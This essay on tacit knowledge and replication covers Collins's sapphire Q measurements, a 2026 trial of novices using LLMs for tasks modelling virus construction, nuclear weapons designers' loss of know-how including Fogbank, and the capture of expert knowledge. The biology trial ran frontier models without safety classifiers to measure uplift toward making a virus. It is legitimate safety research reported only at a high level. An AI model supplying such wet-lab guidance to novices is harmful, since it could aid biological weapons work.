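To measure Q, the physicists hung a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber and made it vibrate with an electric field. They then switched off the field and used a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy also leaks away through the thread, its clamp and any air left in the chamber, which makes Q look lower than it is. It is hard to add energy to the crystal by accident, so an honest mistake was much more likely to produce a low reading than a high one, although Collins notes that cheating would have been easy.

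Western physicists had other reasons for doubt. They knew little about Russian laboratories and suspected that the Moscow group might have special crystals developed for the military. The Russians did nothing to dispel this suspicion. But a high Q for sapphire did not contradict any physical law, and Kip Thorne, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology, strongly supported Braginsky.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow group, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty different ways of hanging it over three weeks, but never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

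An excuse like that would normally discredit a doubtful claim, and Collins remarks that in paranormal research it would have counted almost as disproof. But the Glasgow group carried on, and in the summer of 1999 Checkhov came back with another crystal. After a week's work they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first time anyone had done so in the West. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result. Later a member of the Glasgow group repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

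Watching Checkhov had taught the Glasgow group several things they had not thought to ask about. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run, but he took half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough until the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, whose natural frequencies lie further apart and so are less likely to match the crystal's and drain its energy. He used fine silk where they had used steel piano wire, and he greased it with lard.

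He also greased thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, but found that only some of them had suitable skin. Their laboratory notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

Some of this was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book that a fatty film where the thread met the crystal was important, and they suggested pork fat. A diagram in the book showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken that for a simplification. The book did not explain how much fat to use. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. A Glasgow physicist whom Collins calls Ericson could judge from the band of grease left on a crystal that there was "not quite enough".

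The most useful lesson was how long to keep trying. Before Checkhov's visits, the Glasgow group would accept a reading after getting the same figure several times in a morning. Checkhov would go on for days, changing the setup slightly each time, before he believed a low reading. Collins thinks published papers could easily pass on this kind of information by reporting how many attempts the first success took and how many an experienced person still needs. He admits that under present conventions this would look like weakness.

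Trust mattered because nobody would spend weeks on such work without believing that a high Q was there to find. The leader of the Glasgow group said that he had come to trust Checkhov by working beside him. Checkhov would correctly predict which small changes would improve the reading and which would make it worse. Because he did this on Glasgow's own equipment, it gave some evidence of his skill, although it did not show that sapphire had the Q he claimed. Collins concludes that trust and successful copying each lead to the other. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers similarly told him that they took so much patience to align that nobody would believe they could work without already knowing it.

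### Sorting the obstacles

The 2001 article sorts what people can learn from a visit into five categories. Four closely match the reasons why relational knowledge stays tacit. The other covers abilities like speaking grammatically, which people acquire without knowing the rules, and Collins found that it played no part in the sapphire case. The obstacles in the two studies fit into his later scheme roughly as follows.

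| Obstacle | Kind of tacit knowledge | What removed it, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Rival laser builders answered questions but volunteered nothing | Relational (concealed) | A friend in the other laboratory, or something to trade |
| The transformer's inductance mattered | Relational (unnoticed) | An experienced builder who spotted it |
| Roughly shaped electrodes would do | Relational (unnoticed by the source laboratory) | Contact with a group that had tried it |
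| Nobody could explain the more advanced laser | None, because nobody knew | More research |
| A short thread and a poorer vacuum saved time | Relational (concealed, or not thought worth mentioning) | Watching Checkhov work |
| The type of thread affected the reading | Relational (partly unnoticed, partly needing to be shown) | Working with Checkhov and his silk |
| How carefully to set the clamp and how much grease to use | Relational (needs showing), perhaps partly somatic | A demonstration, then practice |
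| How long to keep trying | Relational (not thought worth mentioning) | A week together, or a line in the paper |
| The crystal was worse than its owner had said | None, because it was a bad part | A check of the notebooks |

Most of the obstacles are relational, so someone could have written down the missing knowledge once they knew it mattered. Ericson's ability to judge the right amount of grease is the hardest to classify, much like the mechanic's ability to hear that a pump is failing. Some physicists had skin too dry to supply the grease that their colleagues' skin produced, so they were missing a material rather than knowledge.

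Neither study found a clear case of collective knowledge, but this is weak evidence about how much physicists have, because a copying attempt reveals only what the copier lacks. The Glasgow and Moscow groups had both trained as physicists and agreed about what counts as a measurement, so the experiment could not have exposed the knowledge they shared. A group of accountants trying to copy the device would have met many more obstacles.

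### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study's five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided the equipment and stated the goals, but gave no instruction apart from safety training.

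They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could search the internet but not use AI, and 77 to a group that could also use large language models (LLMs). These were the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without the usual safety classifiers. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to detect even a fairly large benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4%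 with them. They later calculated that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures look somewhat better for the models. The group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy outside the body), 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). A statistical analysis of all the tasks together, done afterwards, estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with the models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

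The low completion rates may partly reflect a lack of tacit knowledge, since the models did well on written biology tests but the people using them mostly failed at the bench. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may convey techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination better than text can. The group with the models also found them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

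But much of the failure came from poor choices of materials and methods. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat records for one task, which began with choosing materials and a method on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked by their final attempt. Twelve people finished the task, which is about one in five of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so fewer people failed at the bench than the first figure suggested. The models had often given bad advice, though Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

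The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done with a correct plan, because people who worked out the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, participants with a wrong plan would have failed however skilled they were with their hands, so their failure is not evidence about their manual skill.

With cell culture, by contrast, novices did better than the researchers had expected. People traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. That is fairly good evidence that films, text and repeated attempts can sometimes replace a teacher. The laser builders' task was harder in one respect, because their device was new and few people understood it, whereas the novices were learning established techniques that many others had explained and filmed.

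Neither group had a teacher, so the trial could not show how much one would have added. A third group working beside an experienced technician would have tested Collins's claim about personal contact. The trial compared two groups that learned without such contact, one of which had a better-informed but sometimes mistaken source to consult. It also covered only separate tasks, some of them simplified, in a laboratory that was already set up.

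### Reading a failed copy

A copy can fail for at least four reasons: the copiers may lack a piece of knowledge, they may lack a skill, a part may be bad, or the original claim may be false. These failures look the same from the outside, because in each case the device seems correct but does not work.

Changing one thing at a time can show whether a copy fails because the copiers lack knowledge, skill or suitable parts. If the original builder can make the copy work with the copiers' own parts, they lacked either knowledge or skill. To find out which, he can tell them what he did differently. If a group makes working electrodes within days of hearing about the banister rail, it lacked knowledge. If the copiers know exactly what to do and still need weeks of practice, they lacked skill. If the original builder fails with their parts and succeeds with his own, the parts are probably to blame.

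The Glasgow experiments did not follow this plan but eventually came close to it. When Checkhov returned in 1999 he brought a new crystal, so the success could have been due to the crystal or to another week with him. Results from an American-grown crystal then made it unlikely that the Russians owed their results to special material. The later measurement at Stanford showed that at least one member of the Glasgow group could do the work without Checkhov.

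The harder a device is to copy, the less a failed copy counts against the original claim. Suppose someone gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. If nine out of ten attempts would fail even if the claim were true, one failure lowers that probability only to about 47%. If only one in ten would fail, one failure lowers it to about 9%. A copier who does not know how hard the device is to copy cannot tell how much a failure should count, which is another reason for authors to report how many attempts they needed.

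This reasoning assumes that everyone can recognise success. In the early 1970s Collins also visited physicists building gravitational-wave detectors after Joseph Weber had claimed a detection that nobody managed to confirm. A good detector should register the waves if enough of them were arriving, but the physicists disagreed about whether they were. They had to know the right result to tell which detectors worked, and they needed a working detector to find the right result. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. He told Physics Today that failed repetitions alone did not settle the matter, and that Weber's critics also had to persuade others that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling.

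The motive for copying matters too. *Self-correction in science* (Peterson and Panofsky, 2021) distinguishes replication meant to test a result from replication meant to use it in one's own work. The Glasgow group had both aims, since it needed to check the Russian figure and would use the method on crystals for its own detectors. A group that mainly wants a working method has good reason to change any step that causes trouble. If its version then fails, the original group can fairly say that its own method has not been tried.

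Psychologists often face a similar difficulty. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed that researchers repeating psychology experiments had to work out what counted as the same experiment and the same result. If a repeated experiment finds no effect, the original researchers may blame the new team's lack of skill, while the new team may conclude that the effect never existed. Exchanging visits could help, as it did in Glasgow, but psychologists have no equivalent of the smoking wall to show that they have succeeded.

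## Estimating what is lost when nuclear weapons designers leave

Checkhov could return to Glasgow with a better crystal because he was still measuring crystals. Once everyone who has done a job has retired, nobody can make such a visit, and their successors have to estimate what knowledge they lack before they need it. Sociologists have studied this problem closely among nuclear weapons designers. There were never many designers, and the United States has not exploded a weapon to test their work since 1992.

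In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view. They accepted that the explicit knowledge will remain in libraries around the world, but skills decay without practice and die out if the last practitioners train nobody. If design stopped for perhaps two generations, they argued, a country could not recover its weapons by copying old drawings and would have to reinvent much of the work. They compared this with archaeologists who have taught themselves to chip flint in the Stone Age manner but cannot fully tell whether they do it as their ancestors did. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

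### Forty-three people at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943. By then physicists understood the principle of the bomb and knew enough nuclear physics to remove the largest uncertainties. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the nuclear material. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

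Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from jobs that had looked simple. The physicists had expected to buy one component from the army or navy, but neither made anything suitable, so they had to develop it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists for their skill in handling tiny samples. When the theorists struggled with an unfamiliar branch of physics, a British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor, supplied most of the simple intuitions they lacked.

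All this shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but the missing knowledge might have been explicit rather than tacit, such as metallurgy or engineering that the physicists had never needed to learn. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the history suggested it was tacit, though they admitted that historians had not been investigating this question.

### What the designers said about their codes

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore in California, the second American laboratory. They asked how people designed weapons, keeping to unclassified matters. By the late 1980s the designers relied on computer programs, which they called codes, that ran from 100,000 to a million lines. If explicit knowledge had replaced judgement in any field, one would expect it to have done so in weapons design.

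One designer thought the computer codes explained at best 95% of what happened, and sometimes only half. Designers adjusted each code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosive energy came within 25% of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore needed a sense of which parts of a code to trust, which they said came from years of comparing predictions with tests. One had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

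Newcomers with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another put the figure nearer seventy. Designers checked each other's work, and senior designers reviewed younger ones' proposals. Factories also relied on designers to judge parts with a nick or a scratch, because no specification could cover every scratch. Livermore's designers ruled on 150 to 200 reports of such parts a month for each type of weapon.

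These witnesses had an interest in the answer, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and if good judgement depends on testing, that is a reason to oppose one. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought judgement was essential. The computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes, did not claim that codes were enough.

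The three-year halt in testing that began in 1958 provides better evidence, because it doesn't depend on designers' opinions of their own importance. Interviewees remembered that people came to believe their calculations during the halt, especially as some of the older staff left. After testing resumed, one test showed that the designers' confident prediction was wrong, as they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. But this is a single case, and it is stronger evidence for the value of tests than for the value of experienced people.

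### Countries that came later

If documents contained most of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons, later countries should have taken less time than the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the national programmes, and the clearest are below.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from earlier weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
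| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on producing the material, though not on design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet equipment and training, but little about design |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Uncertain |

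Klaus Fuchs, the spy, had worked on the American design. Even with his description and Stalin's full support, the Soviet project took longer than the American one. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for his design centre, and officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up with many times that number. He recalled that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

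The British also had Fuchs, until his arrest, and colleagues who had worked beside him. They wrote a manual from memory and hoped it would spare them the work done at Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's parts clearly but often did not know how to make them, since none of them had seen all of the laboratory's work. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

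Later cases look similar. American officials claimed that China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, and that Pakistan's engineers still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s, when much of what earlier programmes had built by hand was for sale, and bought equipment and software from many countries. It still had no weapon by 1991. One assessment blamed a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also put Iraq's main reactor out of action.

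We can't tell from these durations how long design takes, because every country in the table also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and most had less money than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore say the durations shouldn't be used to conclude that a weapon takes some definite number of months or years.

Two facts in their own evidence are awkward for their argument. The first test in each of the later countries seems to have succeeded, whereas Livermore's first three tests all disappointed, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore was trying something different, however, so these were not failed attempts at copying. Three of the four countries that went on from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb also did so faster than the United States had, which suggests that a group that has already succeeded once can get much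 further on explicit knowledge.

None of the physicists in Collins's laser study had built a working laser from documents alone, but the Soviet Union built a working bomb with a description and no visiting expert. This took a far larger effort. Missing tacit knowledge seems to have slowed these countries and made them use more staff, but not to have stopped any of them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. They qualify the word "uninvented" in three ways. Everyone now knows that the task is possible, which the Americans did not know in 1942, and this would save a later group many false starts. People could learn some of the skills in civil nuclear power or conventional weapons work. And a country willing to accept a cruder weapon than existing programmes wanted might need less skill. They still expect that after a long enough break, even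 a country with complete records would have to make a considerable effort, perhaps one lasting long enough for other countries to notice.

Others have applied the point to disarmament. Mr Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, doubts that states could give up their weapons and rely on rebuilding them quickly, because relearning after a long absence "can be terribly hard". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a large system of people, materials and institutions, and lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

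### The Nth Country Experiment

An experiment that Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967 seems to contradict all this. The laboratory wanted to know whether one more country, the "Nth", could design a weapon from public information. It chose three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about weapons. Declassified papers quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describe the aim as finding out whether "a few capable physicists" could produce a credible design. The work took about three person-years, and Livermore's own experts judged the design credible.

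The experiment is good evidence against reading the designers' testimony to mean that anyone needs ten years at a laboratory to learn to design a nuclear weapon. If a beginner can produce a credible design in three years, most of a designer's ten years of training must go into learning something else. MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed for this when they conceded that nearly all their interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and that older, simpler weapons were more forgiving.

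But the physicists never had to make anything. When they wanted the result of an experiment, they described it on paper, and laboratory staff worked out what would have happened. This removed the part of the job that had given Los Alamos, the Soviet Union and Britain the most trouble. The three physicists also knew from the start that a solution existed. Nobody tested the design, and it was judged credible by experienced designers, whom a country working alone would not have had.

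The experiment therefore tested whether people with good general training could produce a design from public documents, but not whether they could build the device.

### Keeping the knowledge without the tests

After 1992 the American laboratories could no longer train designers through the old apprenticeship. According to Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has spent years studying Livermore, those who stayed regrouped around simulated tests and tried to train a new generation to look after weapons it could not test. Design teams had no new designs to work on, and even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could frighten them. Scientists also tried to use modern physics to make sense of results from the 1950s and 1960s that had lain in filing cabinets for decades.

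The laboratories also filmed interviews with retired designers and collected their papers. Los Alamos now has a classified library, the National Security Research Center, where staff in six digitizing laboratories preserve records dating back to the first weapons (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *The Vault*, 2020).

Organisations can lose track of such records without anyone destroying them. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile between 1952 and 1989, and its staff documented the work throughout. After the FBI raided the plant over its environmental record and production ended, the files were boxed and put in a vault. They were nearly forgotten there, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos staff have since recovered the files, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) credits them with helping it make better-informed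 decisions.

Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted people from Rocky Flats as well as its records. Frank Gibbs, who was at Rocky Flats until it closed in 2005, joined the laboratory's senior leadership in 2018 and told the laboratory that his manufacturing experience at Rocky Flats had been "key". By then Los Alamos had made a core of its own. Its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* dates the restored capability to April 2003, about fourteen years after Rocky Flats stopped production.

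These efforts seem to have kept the profession going better than the word "uninvention" suggested. The laboratories have certified their weapons for more than thirty years without a test. This is surprising if know-how is a stock held by individuals, since each retirement would reduce it. It is less surprising if colleagues keep making know-how as they work on problems together, since a laboratory with real problems would then go on producing competent people, although they would be competent at somewhat different things. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, took the second kind of view in 2007, when he described tacit knowledge as transactional.

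The second view fits how the laboratories have lasted. It doesn't settle whether their judgements are still right, because the people who certify a weapon rely on the same judgement that is in question. After the break in testing that began in 1958, it took a nuclear test to show that confident people were mistaken.

### Fogbank

Fogbank provides the clearest case of a weapons complex trying to repeat its own earlier work. The name is a code name for a material in some American warheads, whose composition and use are secret. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, began to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed a new supply of Fogbank.

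*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress, reports that by 2000 almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. NNSA had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s, and its contractors had dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot line.

NNSA saw the danger and planned for it. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning, practise on the pilot line in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case the material could not be made. None of this went to plan:

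- The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. Nobody had built a new manufacturing plant on the site for thirty years.
- Work on the pilot line stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the money to other weapons, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned.
- The agency dropped the substitute almost at once. The Navy preferred the proven material, computer models could not show that a new one would behave identically, and officials were confident that they could make Fogbank because they had made it before.

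The agency had reason to doubt that confidence. An earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. In its review of that project, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problem, $23 million to work on a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

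Los Alamos later published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the original personnel "were no longer available", according to a line quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. They followed the old process as closely as they could but still got poor material, because the modern process removed an impurity that the material needed and the old process had left in. Nobody in the old plant had known that the impurity mattered, so nobody had recorded the need to preserve it. Years earlier, one of the people quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi had warned in general terms that "equivalent materials are never exactly equivalent".

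Fogbank is therefore a poor example of knowledge lost when workers retired. The old workers could not have told their successors about the impurity, though they might have helped in other ways, for example by noticing early that a batch looked wrong. The old plant and its suppliers had preserved the useful impurity, much as a shut door preserved the finish in Collins's kind of case. To keep this knowledge, NNSA would have had to keep a production line running, or analyse samples of the old material thoroughly while it could still compare them with new ones.

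In answers reproduced in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe or lost the knowledge of how to make the material. It blamed the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch, although it conceded that retirements had made this harder. The agency may not have forgotten the recipe, but people who had it could not make the material until they discovered something the recipe left out, and it seems fair to call that a gap in their knowledge.

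It is less clear how much of the delay came from the gap. GAO noted that the plant's opening and the warhead were late by almost exactly the same amount, and thought that better management could have avoided or reduced the delay. The dates support this. The plant was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year later, and the agency was making good material by the spring of 2008. Relearning in the new plant therefore took about two years, as the agency had originally planned. The agency had estimated its loss roughly correctly but failed to protect the time it had set aside for relearning.

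Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* draws an optimistic conclusion from the Los Alamos account. Some people had cited the Fogbank trouble as a reason to replace old warheads with a new design, but the group argues that existing programmes solved the problem once somebody gave it priority. This conclusion is reasonable for a material whose quality a laboratory can check.

### Four questions for an estimate

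An organisation can roughly estimate its losses by asking who has done the whole task, when they last did it, what they can still test, and how long relearning took elsewhere. Staff on the Fogbank programme could have answered all four questions in 2000, and the weapons designers can answer most of them now.

| Question | Making Fogbank, asked in 2000 | Designing a warhead, asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
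| Who has done the whole task? | Almost nobody still employed | A few people near or past retirement |
| When did they last do it? | Around the end of the 1980s | No later than 1992 |
| What can still be tested? | The finished material | Parts and simulations, but not the explosion |
| How long did relearning take elsewhere? | The W87 refurbishment ran two years late | No close match; Britain took five years with veterans |

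The first question is whether the team's experience covers the whole task, because partial experience can mislead. Britain's veterans looked like a complete team until they tried to make the parts that none of them had worked on. It helps to list the stages of the job and the people who have worked on each one. If a stage has no names beside it, the organisation has already lost that experience, even if it still employs many experts.

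The date testing stopped matters because people who have done the task leave at a fairly predictable rate. Suppose there were fifty designers at that time, spread evenly across careers that last thirty years after training. About 33 would remain after ten years, 17 after twenty and none after thirty. The real numbers surely differed, but designers' ages are consistent with this estimate. A designer who joined at 27 and completed ten years of training in 1992 would be 71 in 2026. Younger colleagues have learned from such people, perhaps very well, but they have never seen a test prove them wrong.

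To estimate the relearning time, the organisation should look at how long others took before asking its own experts, since experts have been badly wrong in this field. The planners of Los Alamos allowed for 43 people, and Khariton's superiors thought his figure of 70 extravagant. The comparison needs some care. The fourteen years between the closure of Rocky Flats and the first new core at Los Alamos overstate the difficulty, because nobody was trying hard for part of that time. The two years for Fogbank leave out the earlier work on the pilot line, so they understate it.

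The estimate may show that it is reasonable to let a skill go. Suppose that five people could have kept a small Fogbank line running for fifteen years, at $300,000 a year each. They would have cost $22.5 million, about what NNSA later spent on solving the production problem. On those figures, keeping the team would have paid only if the agency also counted the value of avoiding the year's delay, or the other $47 million that the delay cost. An organisation that probably won't need the skill again could sensibly decide not to keep the team.

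That calculation works only where somebody can tell success from failure. Tests exposed the faulty Fogbank before it went into a warhead, so the loss cost money and caused a year's delay. Where nothing can be tested, a loss may go unnoticed, and so cost nothing, for a long time. In the 1990s a senior figure at Los Alamos imagined a team finding, twenty years later, that a stored weapon had changed in appearance, and telephoning the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe and would still work. He wondered whether the team could rely on the answer they were given.

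## Getting practitioners' knowledge into words

An organisation can try to write down what its experts know before they leave. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as having two stages. Somebody obtains the knowledge from the expert, then puts it into a form that others can use, such as a decision tree or a set of if-then rules.

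Most organisations would begin by interviewing the experts, because this takes only time and a quiet room. If the answers were incomplete, they might send somebody to watch the experts work. They might then ask the experts to record decisions as they make them, and finally try to infer rules from a large collection of past decisions.

### Asking experts

An interviewer can work from a list of questions, ask the expert to think aloud, or have her draw a map of how the ideas in her field connect. In cognitive task analysis, the interviewer takes her through a job one decision at a time. Wang and colleagues used this method in 2024 with four expert mathematics tutors to find out how they respond when a child makes a mistake. They described the response in three steps. The tutor works out what kind of error it is (a guess, say, or a careless slip), picks a strategy, and decides what she wants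 the strategy to achieve. There are about ten strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, and about ten aims.

A new tutor could learn the vocabulary of the job from these steps, but not which of the ten strategies suits the child in front of her. Ryle's chess player had the same trouble with his maxims. Interviews are generally good at collecting the names, steps and options that experts are aware of, but bad at capturing the judgement they use to choose among them. Experts can also be wrong about their own reasons. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, cites psychological research showing that people readily credit a success to the wrong cause, and adds that even scientists do this.

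Neither fault shows in a transcript, which reads just as smoothly with a step missing. The faults show when newcomers who have read the guide keep going back to the expert with questions. An organisation can find them sooner by having a newcomer work from the draft while the expert watches in silence. Each time the expert wants to interrupt, she has noticed something she left out. Nobody can check the films of retired weapons designers this way once the designers have died.

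The most ambitious attempts to write down what experts know by asking them were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied many if-then rules to a case. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University, advised doctors on serious bacterial infections and held several hundred rules. Under a typical rule, if an organism had a certain shape, took a certain stain and grew without oxygen, it was probably a certain kind of bacterium. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Specialists who did not know which treatments came from the program judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

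So in a narrow subject, rules obtained from experts could do as well as the experts, but the rules were hard to get. A "knowledge engineer" would interview a specialist, write some rules, run them on real cases and show the specialist the mistakes. She would explain what the rules had overlooked, and the engineer would add another, which might conflict with earlier ones. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this work its bottleneck, and it became known as the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck". If an engineer and a specialist agreed on four usable rules a day, for example, a system with 500 rules would take them 125 working days, and one with 10,000 rules would take about ten years. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, had a system called XCON with thousands of rules for working out which parts each customer's order needed. Its staff had to keep rewriting the rules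 because the company kept bringing out new parts.

Expert systems usually failed near the limits of what their builders had asked about. A program would answer one case sensibly and then give a foolish answer to a similar case that its rules didn't cover, without warning the user. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked the example of a medical program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car.

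In the 1980s, Collins helped build an expert system for growing semiconductor crystals, working on its rules with a crystal grower, Robert Draper. Interviews produced a reasonable set of rules, but Collins also worked beside Draper in the laboratory and learned things there that had not come up in the interviews. He concluded that an expert system can help people who already have enough of the skill to fill in what its rules leave out. By that reasoning, a system tested only by specialists will look more complete than it is, because they supply the missing parts without noticing.

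### Watching them work

An observer may see things that an expert would never think to mention, as the Glasgow physicists did when Checkhov used silk thread where they had used steel. Management writers' favourite example comes from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). In the 1980s engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were developing a home bread-making machine, and their first prototype made poor bread. A master baker could not tell them what was wrong. One of the team, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to him and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. The engineers redesigned the machine to do something similar, and the bread improved.

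Nonaka and Takeuchi used the story to support a general theory. In the first stage, socialization, people pick up tacit knowledge from one another by working together, as Tanaka did. In the second, externalization, they put it into words or designs. They then combine it with other explicit knowledge and practice using the result until it becomes tacit again. Many companies liked the idea that they could convert their experts' know-how into documents and products.

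Gourlay doubts that the story shows this. Nonaka and Takeuchi describe the problem in one place as the taste of the bread and in another as the kneading. He points out that taste depends on the ingredients, how long the dough matures and the baking, but not on the kneading. If taste was the problem, the engineers may have solved it by accident while changing other things. Kneading does affect texture, though, and most people would count texture when they call bread good, which weakens this objection. Gourlay also notes that the team experimented a great deal with its prototypes, and that the published story leaves out what those experiments contributed. Baking loaves with and without the twist would have been an obvious check.

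Gourlay thinks that even if the twist mattered, nobody converted tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tanaka learned to knead by kneading, and the engineers then designed a new way of making bread that suited a machine. British bakeries were already kneading large batches by machine in the 1940s. He borrows a comparison with flight, which people achieved by changing the problem after they failed to imitate birds.

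Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing what people did in each case. They found that the machine reproduces only a few of the baker's actions, all of which people can do the same way every time. The rest of its success depends on people, who have to choose a flour that works in the machine, measure it, put the loaf tin in properly and decide whether the bread is good enough to eat. A master baker doesn't need this help. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a "social prosthesis", meaning that it fills a gap in a human activity and works because people have rearranged the activity around it.

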